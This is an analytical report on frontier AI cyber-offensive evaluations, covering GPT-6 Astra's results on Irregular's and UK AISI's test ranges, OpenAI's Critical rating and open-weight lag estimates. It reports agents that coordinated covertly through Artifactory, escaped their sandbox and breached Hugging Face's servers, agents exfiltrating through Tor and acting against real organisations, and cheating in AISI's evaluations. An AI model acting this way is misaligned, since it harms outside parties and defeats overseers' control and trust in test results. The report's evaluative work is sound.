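Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber and two other private test suites, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges. CyScenarioBench simulates long operations, and each Atomic Challenge is a short task with one objective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that FrontierCyber contained seven Elite challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
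|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The predicted difficulty of the challenges did not match the models' results very well. Sol succeeded about equally often on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Irregular did not publish the number of challenges in those three bands, so chance may explain some of this. The features that make a system hard for human researchers may also matter less to a model. "Hard" describes what engineers expected, so Astra's 39% is not strong evidence that it can do work that experts would find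 hard in practice.

If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply that more than half of Astra's 86 successes were on Medium or Hard challenges, and that fewer than a third of all the challenges were Easy.

There were only seven Elite challenges, so Astra's failure to solve any of them is weak evidence that it can't solve challenges that hard. A model with a 30% chance of solving each one, which was Astra's rate on Medium challenges, would fail all seven about 8% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only success rates above about 35%.

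Some FrontierCyber challenges use old software with known flaws and test only whether the model can build an exploit, so the 86 successes also do not represent 86 zero-days. Irregular says Astra found and exploited multiple zero-days that Sol had missed, but does not say how many of the successes depended on them.

Across all three suites, Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. The actual saving would depend on what OpenAI charges for each model.

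### Short tasks and long operations

The Atomic Challenges alone would have shown much less difference between the models, because Sol had already nearly saturated two of the three areas.

Evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools, is an exception. Both models succeeded only about half the time, so Astra had plenty of room to improve on Sol but barely did. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic tasks at least once, and the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks because it never failed in the other two areas. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in its earlier evaluation. Astra therefore got better at breaking into systems without getting similarly better at staying hidden, which a state service often needs to do in a long espionage operation.

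CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can connect many steps into one operation. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company analyses a real incident, turns the attacker's choices into an attack tree (a diagram of the possible steps and what each one requires), and builds a new simulated network around the tree. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. The model has to choose between routes and recover from its own mistakes.

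Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. Across the nine it solved, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts, compared with 45% for Sol across its own six, if each scenario counts equally in the averages. Irregular acknowledges that simulated networks can't fully reproduce real defenders and staff, so success rates may be lower in a real operation.

On a slightly different set of 13 scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Even allowing for the different sets, the gap is large enough to suggest that an attacker who avoids commercial services still gives up a good deal of capability in long operations.

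### What the reported exploits achieved

Irregular describes three of Astra's zero-days. The most serious, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker who could reach the database server over a network run commands on it with the database's privileges. The flaw affected several versions, including the latest.

Astra found another flaw, in the heavily studied code of a common browser's JavaScript engine, and its exploit ran code inside the affected process. But Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for this challenge, so the exploit, like Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, could not by itself take over an ordinary user's computer.

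The third flaw affected an up-to-date phone. It let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. An attacker would first have to get the app installed and granted that permission, so the extra access is useful but limited.

All three count as successes in the same total, although some would be much more useful to an attacker than others. Irregular has not named the products, because the flaws may still be in systems people use, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious each flaw is. The number of challenges solved is good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at this kind of work, but it does not show how much damage Astra could do.

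### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the Critical level for cybersecurity one step above High. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

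"Hardened" means a system has strong extra defences, but the definition does not specify how strong, or how many systems count as "many". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra met, though its plain-language summary is closer to the one about zero-days.

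One piece of evidence was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Each flaw is scored by the fraction of 16 steps toward running code of the attacker's choice that a model demonstrates over five attempts, and the final score is the average across all flaws. A single attempt that runs such code earns all 16 steps for that flaw.

A perfect score therefore means that Astra succeeded at least once in five attempts on every flaw, not that it succeeds every time. If attempts were independent, a model with a 50% chance of success on each would still score 100% about 27% of the time. Even so, Mythos Preview had gained full control on only 21 of the 41 flaws a few months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) adds that Mythos Preview had occasional human hints.

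Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the test also gives the model the known flaw, the patch and debugging tools, so it doesn't measure whether a model could find a flaw and compromise a complete browser. OpenAI thought contamination might have inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one.

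OpenAI then built its own version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, although the task only required known flaws. Astra can't have found those zero-days from memory, so this test is stronger evidence than the perfect score.

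In another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, such as programs that read files or run untrusted code, and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI says it does not rely on such software alone for its own security but adds further layers of isolation, so the test shows skill against single layers of defence.

The most direct evidence came from two long attacks on widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a browser exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. The experts noticed that the test version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official release, which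 took another 12 hours. In the other attack, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

### Why Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets

Irregular concluded that Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This conclusion and OpenAI's rating can both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. Neither company defines exactly what it counts as hardened, and Irregular's "fully hardened" may be a higher standard than OpenAI's.

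The tests also differed in resources. OpenAI's browser attack took 41 hours and used up to 64 subagents, which could mean about 2,600 hours of agent time. OpenAI also chose the targets and allowed web access, while Irregular reported that its tests had no web access. Irregular did not publish the budget for each challenge, but running all 226 challenges at OpenAI's scale would be extremely expensive. A well-resourced actor who wanted one particular browser exploit would probably work more like OpenAI's experts and spend a large budget on that one target.

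If OpenAI's account is correct, one success is stronger evidence of what Astra can do than its failures in Irregular's tests, because failures at a limited budget do not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. The account is hard to check because OpenAI has not named the browser or the operating system, and its descriptions of the exploit differ slightly. *Path to Astra* describes a chain that combined several flaws in the operating system, while the system card describes an exploit that used one flaw. The system card also mentions "several" expert-supervised evaluations but gives results for only two, so readers cannot tell whether Astra failed in others.

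The experts gave Astra no research ideas, but they discovered that its first browser exploit worked only against a weakened version of the browser. Without them, Astra might have stopped after 29 hours with an exploit that failed on real users' browsers. An attacker could make the same correction by testing the exploit on an ordinary copy of the browser, so their help weakens the claim of full autonomy more than it reduces the danger.

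The larger gap is that OpenAI's claim about "many" systems rests on results from two targets. Its published evidence supports the claim that Astra can defeat some hardened software when it has the source code and a large budget. The broader claim depends on OpenAI's judgement that these results would carry over to other systems. Later evidence makes that judgement more plausible. Astra also solved a hardened network built by UK AISI in every completed run, though with some defences switched off, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

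OpenAI may also have been right to use the rating before the evidence was complete. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development, and OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra to put them in place. If OpenAI had waited for Astra to break many hardened systems, the safeguards would have come too late. The rating is therefore partly a decision about acceptable risk, and other evaluators should not treat it as a precise measurement.

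### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models under reduced safeguards, in an environment without direct internet access. The agents had already been using Artifactory, a shared store for software, as an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fixed the Artifactory flaw they were exploiting by 6 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents then used another zero-day in Artifactory to reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. None of this would have raised the agents'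 scores, because ExploitGym gives credit only for exploiting the assigned flaw. Earlier benchmarks had suggested that models could find zero-days, but had not shown many agents cooperating for days against a live company. Astra took no part in the attack, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to Sol. Irregular had found Sol weak at coordinating operations and staying coherent over long tasks. The breach gives a lower bound on capability against a real target, but a single accident is not enough to calculate a success rate.

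### Irregular's ties to AI developers

Irregular is not fully independent of the companies whose models it tests. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* lists Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as customers and says that Irregular also helps train their models to be safer. The $1.5 billion valuation, from a funding round that was not yet final in September 2026, is more than three times the $450 million that CNBC reported for the previous year, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Irregular may hesitate to embarrass its customers, but it also gains when developers and governments believe that models are dangerous enough to need expert testing, so it is hard to predict which way its interests would bias the results. Because the challenges are private, outsiders cannot rerun them to check for bias.

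Irregular has also had trouble isolating its tests. In incidents disclosed that summer, a configuration error let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents exploited a flaw to get out. Irregular said in August that there were no open issues, but *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether other clients had been affected.

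Irregular itself says that Astra had no internet access during its tests. If it did have access, Astra could have looked up published exploits for the challenges with known flaws, though this would have helped much less with zero-days. The comparison with Sol is more reliable than either model's absolute score because Irregular ran both on the same snapshot.

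## The UK AI Security Institute's test networks, up to Zero Energy

OpenAI and Anthropic are both customers of Irregular. AISI has also tested their models. As a government body, it does not sell them anything, but it depends on their cooperation. After an incident in one of its tests, AISI explained that it can switch off the developers' misuse filters because it is a trusted testing partner.

At first AISI adapted public CTF tasks. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said these tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, which it keeps private.

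### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours to complete. Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, AISI's experts arranged the flaws in a sequence, so a model that searches thoroughly enough can always find a route. Neither range has defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI said in April 2026 that it could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

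Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version succeeded six times, up from three for the early version. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 never completed it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit.

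AISI and its American counterpart CAISI later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. In their joint assessment, CAISI noted that four publicly released closed models had already completed the range. The table shows each result with a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Plausible success rate |
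|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Best publicly released closed model by July | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

These ranges overlap a great deal. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in nine of twenty attempts on The Last Ones, three by the older version and six by the newer. If those nine successes had been distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the versions would have differed by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower suggests that it is, but the difference on The Last Ones is too small to establish it. Press reports that the model's success rate "doubled" therefore overstate the evidence.

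The number of completed runs also exaggerates small differences in skill. If a model completes each of 32 steps independently with probability *q*, it completes the whole range with probability *q*³². A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of its runs, one at 96% would finish 27%, and one at 98.4% would finish 60%. These figures are illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one. But they help explain how models could go, within a few months, from never finishing the range to finishing it in most runs.

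The average number of steps completed is less sensitive to this effect. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, another open-weight Chinese model, reached step 11. A count of completed runs alone would have shown Kimi K3's one success but not that it usually got about halfway.

### How AISI estimates a time horizon

AISI uses its suite of shorter tasks to estimate each model's cyber time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 80%. The standard calculation has three steps:

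1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert.
2. Run the model on every task and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the task's length.
3. Find the length at which the curve falls to 80%.

In a commonly used curve, the log-odds of success, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), fall by a constant amount *b* each time the task doubles in length. Together, *b* and the model's success rate at any one length then determine the horizon.

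In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 5.9 at the later one. CyberScoop reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded every trend line AISI had measured.

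The method stopped working at this point because both models completed nearly all of the 12-hour tasks, the longest in the set. Their success rates never fell to 80%, so the estimated horizon depends on assumptions about tasks that nobody has tested. The table gives the horizon for four combinations of these assumptions.

| Success rate on 12-hour tasks | Horizon if *b* = 1 | Horizon if *b* = 0.5 |
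|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35 hours | 104 hours |
| 99% | 111 hours | about 1,000 hours |

Models with 95% and 99% success rates would both usually fail at most one of twenty tasks, so AISI would need many more long tasks to tell them apart. The same nearly perfect record could therefore reflect a horizon of less than a week of human work or one of half a working year. A doubling time calculated from these two models would depend mostly on the assumptions.

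The estimates also used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and higher limits greatly lengthen the horizon. A trend measured at a fixed limit can still be useful for comparing models over time, but it does not show the most they can do.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where it could build itself without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that he based his comments on AISI's research, and it cites the shorter doubling times. Progress on hacking tasks is relevant to general programming ability, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can design its own successors.

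### Cheating in the tests

In July 2026, UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such cheating can distort scores even when the tasks are private. The finding alone does not show how much cheating raised the scores, because it may have occurred in only a small share of the runs in each evaluation.

Its effect depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a model can honestly solve a share *s* of its attempts and manages to cheat in a share *c* of the rest. Its measured score is then:

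s + (1 − s) × c

If *c* is 10%, an honest score of 60% rises to 64%, which hardly matters, but an honest score of 2% rises to almost 12%, nearly six times as high. The distortion is therefore worst on the hardest tasks, which determine whether a model seems to have reached a new level. A few undetected shortcuts on the longest tasks could noticeably raise an estimated time horizon.

Evaluators who detect cheating must also decide how to count it. Suppose a model is credited with 30 successes in 100 attempts, but six of those successes involved cheating. Counting the six as failures gives 24%, while excluding them gives 24 of 94, or 25.5%. The first figure is the safer lower bound, but it may understate the model's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task legitimately without it.

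Cheating is also harder to define in hacking than in mathematics, because much of a hacker's job is finding unintended ways in. A reasonable criterion is whether the same action would work against a real target. An agent that reads the answer from the scoring software has shown nothing about its ability to attack a real target, but one that exploits a server the testers misconfigured by accident has shown a useful skill, even if the testers did not mean to test it. Evaluators often need to read the log of a run to tell which happened. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps them follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

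### The design of Zero Energy

In April, AISI expected that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models from one another, and it began to build harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range has stronger security than The Last Ones and that AISI did not plant a route through it. Zero Energy is therefore an open-path test like Irregular's FrontierCyber, but its target is a whole company network.

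The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. AISI built its network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security, the network has three Active Directory forests, for corporate work, systems management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and computers, and a forest is a self-contained installation with its own administrators. Taking over the corporate forest should therefore not give an intruder control of the research forest. Administrators had to use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic. The machines also ran endpoint protection, which is software that detects and blocks malicious activity.

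The model started on a machine with standard security testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, not of the whole company. It had to submit the password hash of the built-in administrator account there as proof, so the testers did not have to trust the model's own report, as with the secret values in FrontierCyber. A password hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker can sometimes use it in place of the password. AISI gave the models this objective and no hints.

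AISI also disabled internet access. It had allowed access in some earlier tests because a human attacker would have it. On 28 July, its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network, and AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A closed network makes such incidents much less likely and prevents a model from looking up answers, but it also removes information and tools that a real attacker could use, which may have made the task harder.

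### Results by model

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer version of GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Many headlines used this time, but the median of 15.4 hours better reflects how long the model normally takes. Professionals in the ARTEMIS study cost about $60 an hour, so $168 would pay for less than three hours of a human tester's work at that rate.

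GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra cost the same per token, its median run used about 187 million. The limit of 100 million tokens that AISI set for The Last Ones would then have stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's runs before they succeeded, and AISI might have reported that the model usually failed.

After twelve successes in twelve attempts, the model's true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹², which is 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, when *p* is about 74%. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes, the lower limit is about 72%. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run stopped early because of an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model. Even if AISI had counted that run as a failure,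 the lower limit would still be about 62%.

The difference between Sol and the newer models is much clearer here than any difference on The Last Ones. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, the chance of such a split with GPT-6.2 Astra's record would be 1 in 455 for two equally good models. The jump from no successes to all successes can overstate the difference in skill, because a long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Astra solved 2.5 times as many of FrontierCyber's separate challenges as Sol did.

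The models' methods may be more informative than their number of successes. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined clues from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They also drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by recognising a series of fairly familiar weaknesses. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI said the findings support a Critical rating for both models on OpenAI's scale.

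AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI admitted progress during the year had outrun its forecasts, even though it kept raising them. The range took five months to build, slightly longer than AISI's last estimate of how long the horizon takes to double. Zero Energy can no longer distinguish the two Astra models by success rate, only by speed and cost, so it was already close to saturated when AISI first used it.

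### The router error

The test's most important weakness is a misconfigured router. AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but the router let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then directly reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers, the servers that manage Active Directory accounts. AISI says the models in effect began from a position of "assumed compromise", though still without any login.

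More runs would not have corrected this, because every run had the same faulty router. The lower limit of 74% accounts only for chance, so it applies only to attacks on this network from this starting position. The models' success rate from outside could be much lower. The result is not evidence that Astra can break through a hardened company's outer defences.

It remains good evidence about what happens after an attacker gets in. Real intruders often begin with some inside access, as Storm-0940 did with the stolen ConnectWise credentials, and security testers start from an assumed compromise to save time. The models still had to start from a connection without a login and gain control of the research part of the network. A real attacker would also notice and use the flaw in the router, so this was not cheating in the sense above. The next version will have stronger network isolation, and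 AISI will test outside and inside starts separately.

### Missing defences and other caveats

The network had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI to respond to alerts. The median successful run lasted 15.4 hours for one model and almost two days for the other, which would give a competent security team many chances to notice the intruder and disconnect the affected machines. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about half the time on Irregular's evasion tasks, so there is little reason to assume that it would stay hidden. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC likewise said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But many organisations have no one monitoring their networks at night or at weekends, and a five-hour run fits into one night.

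AISI had also turned off virtualisation-based security, a group of Windows protections that keep sensitive data in a separate compartment, because they did not work well on simulated computers running inside virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets in a computer's memory. Intruders commonly steal these secrets to move to other machines, so turning it off matters in a test of whether a model can spread through a Windows network and take over an administrator's account. Credential Guard could have closed some routes completely, or the models might have found others with more effort. AISI would need to run the test with the protections on to find out which.

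The other differences from a real company point in both directions:

- The machines had patches only from before September 2026, which may have left some known flaws open. With the internet off, the models could not look those flaws up.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations use cloud services to manage identities. This made the test less representative but not clearly easier.
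- There were no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems to exploit. Both are common ways into real companies, so their absence made the test harder.
- The goal was narrow. A model that recovers an administrator's hash has not yet found the valuable research, copied it out or kept its access for months.

Another AISI exercise partly fills the gap on cloud systems. Its engineers had frontier models look for misconfigurations in AISI's own research platform. One model found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, and UK AISI put the cost at under £150. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain. The platform was a real system, but its owner ran the search, so the exercise doesn't show how the model would do against a defender.

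AISI treats the Zero Energy results as a lower bound. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the model could improve them, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The NCSC also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Haigh bases this judgement on the security practices the NCSC usually sees. The Zero Energy results support it only indirectly, because AISI tested one simulated network rather than a sample of real ones.

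SpecterOps, which helped to build both The Last Ones and Zero Energy, says in *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) that it was already working with OpenAI on continuous security testing and "advanced skills training". This does not mean that OpenAI saw either range, and the announcement does not specify whose skills the training was for. But a range built by experts who also advise a developer may favour that developer's models if success on it depends on the techniques those experts know best. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It plans to test other companies' models, which would show whether the result is general.

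### How far open-weight models lag behind

Few attackers can use Astra without its safeguards today. AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag gives a rough idea of how long that will last. To measure the lag, an evaluator takes a new open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and compares their release dates. AISI's July 2026 estimate was four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

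The estimated lag depends on what counts as performing equally well. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. If a single success is enough, the lag on this range was about three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best public closed models succeeded in six or seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between Kimi K3's one success and the early Mythos Preview's three, but clearly not the difference between one and seven. The lag is therefore probably longer for a reliable attack than for a first success.

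UK AISI also warned that the July figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag that held while closed models improved steadily could grow after a sudden advance, particularly if the advance required much more computing power or a training method that its developer kept secret. The lag could also shrink if other developers quickly learned to reproduce the advance. Undefended ranges may also understate the gap, because open and closed models look equally capable once both can complete them. On Irregular's long scenarios, the best open-weight model was still far behind Astra.

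Adding the lag to a release date gives a rough forecast. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an equally capable open-weight model between early January and early April 2027. The ten-month lag at the top of the 2025 range would put it in July. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh uses a lag of four to six months and expects Astra's level of cyber capability to reach open models during 2027. A window as wide as a year is sensible because little is known about the lag after a large jump.

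The lag understates how long the capability exists in private, because it starts from the public release. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August, almost a month before the release, and must have had the model even earlier. If a laboratory or a state never announces a model, outsiders have no starting date. The lag is therefore much more useful for predicting when criminals will have what the best public models can do now than for estimating what a state already has.

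Once an open-weight model reaches that level, the results of tests run without safeguards will apply to far more attackers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that such models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models. An open-weight model may also be cheaper to run, as the models in the July study were. AISI warns that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare. The NCSC has told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

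## From a test result to an estimate about a particular attacker

AISI showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over part of one simulated network, but a bank or a ministry wants to know what a particular criminal group or foreign intelligence service could do with such a model. That depends on what the attacker can already do and whether the model helps with the parts of an attack that the attacker finds hard. Analysts therefore divide an attack into stages and estimate the attacker's chances of success or costs at each stage.

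### How one weak stage limits an attack

Suppose an attack has five stages, and the attacker succeeds 90% of the time at four of them but only 10% of the time at the other. The attack works only if every stage does, so the overall chance of success is:

0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 6.6%

If the attacker then gets a private tool that raises the weak stage to 90%, the chance becomes:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The attacker now needs fewer than two attempts per success on average, instead of about 15. Making the other four stages perfect would have raised the overall chance of success to only 10%. An outsider testing with public tools could be right about four of the five stages and still underestimate this attacker's chance of success by a factor of nine. The mean success rate across the stages doesn't reflect most of this change, since it rises only from 74% to 90%.

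This calculation assumes that what happens at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at another. In practice, an attacker who sets off an alarm while breaking in will find the later stages harder, and multiplying separately measured success rates will then give a figure that is too high.

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's stages can give too low an estimate when targets differ. Suppose an attack has two stages, each with an average success rate of 50%. If the stages are independent, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. But if half the targets are careless, with a 90% success rate at both stages, and half are careful, with a 10% rate at both, the attack succeeds 41% of the time. Analysts can avoid assuming independence by estimating the chance of success at each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded, but these rates are harder to measure because fewer test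 runs reach the later stages.

### Google DeepMind's cost method

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, proposed a way to find the difficult stages and estimate how much AI helps with them. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that the main danger is a collapse in cost. Some stages have been so expensive that only well-resourced actors could carry out complex attacks, and AI could make those stages cheap. Their method has four steps:

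1. Collect a "basket" of typical attack chains, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation.
2. Find the stages that cost attackers the most time, money or skill.
3. Test an AI model on tasks that represent those stages.
4. Estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of each attack.

The team built the basket from records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's data on past incidents. It chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. Some of the records came from Google's monitoring of its own Gemini models, which doesn't cover attackers who run a model privately.

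To find the costly phases of an attack, ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 famous attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

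| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares give a simple estimate of how much AI could save an attacker. If phase *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of an attack's cost and AI cuts that phase's cost by a fraction *rᵢ*, the total saving, as a fraction of the attack's cost, is the sum of *wᵢ* × *rᵢ* over all phases. Halving the cost of weaponisation would cut the average attack's cost by about 18%, while halving the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%.

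The costs of an attack's stages add up, but the chances of success at each stage multiply, so a tool that helps with one stage can reduce the total cost modestly and still make a decisive difference to the chance of success. Even if AI made weaponisation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. A state might barely notice that saving, but a group with nobody able to do weaponisation could now attempt an attack that it could not attempt before.

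The cost shares are rough because they come from ten employees of one company and only 13 attacks. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. All the attacks became public, so the sample may be a poor guide to operations that stay hidden.

For the third step, the team used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It could enter only 30 commands per challenge, a very low limit by later standards. It often made simple errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of one idea.

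The model did best at operational security, which means avoiding detection and attribution, with a success rate of 40%, compared with 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for vulnerability exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues link its skill at evasion mainly to installation and to command and control, which together make up less than 10% of the average cost in the expert survey. This skill would therefore save an attacker little money, but it might greatly improve the chance of success against a well-monitored target.

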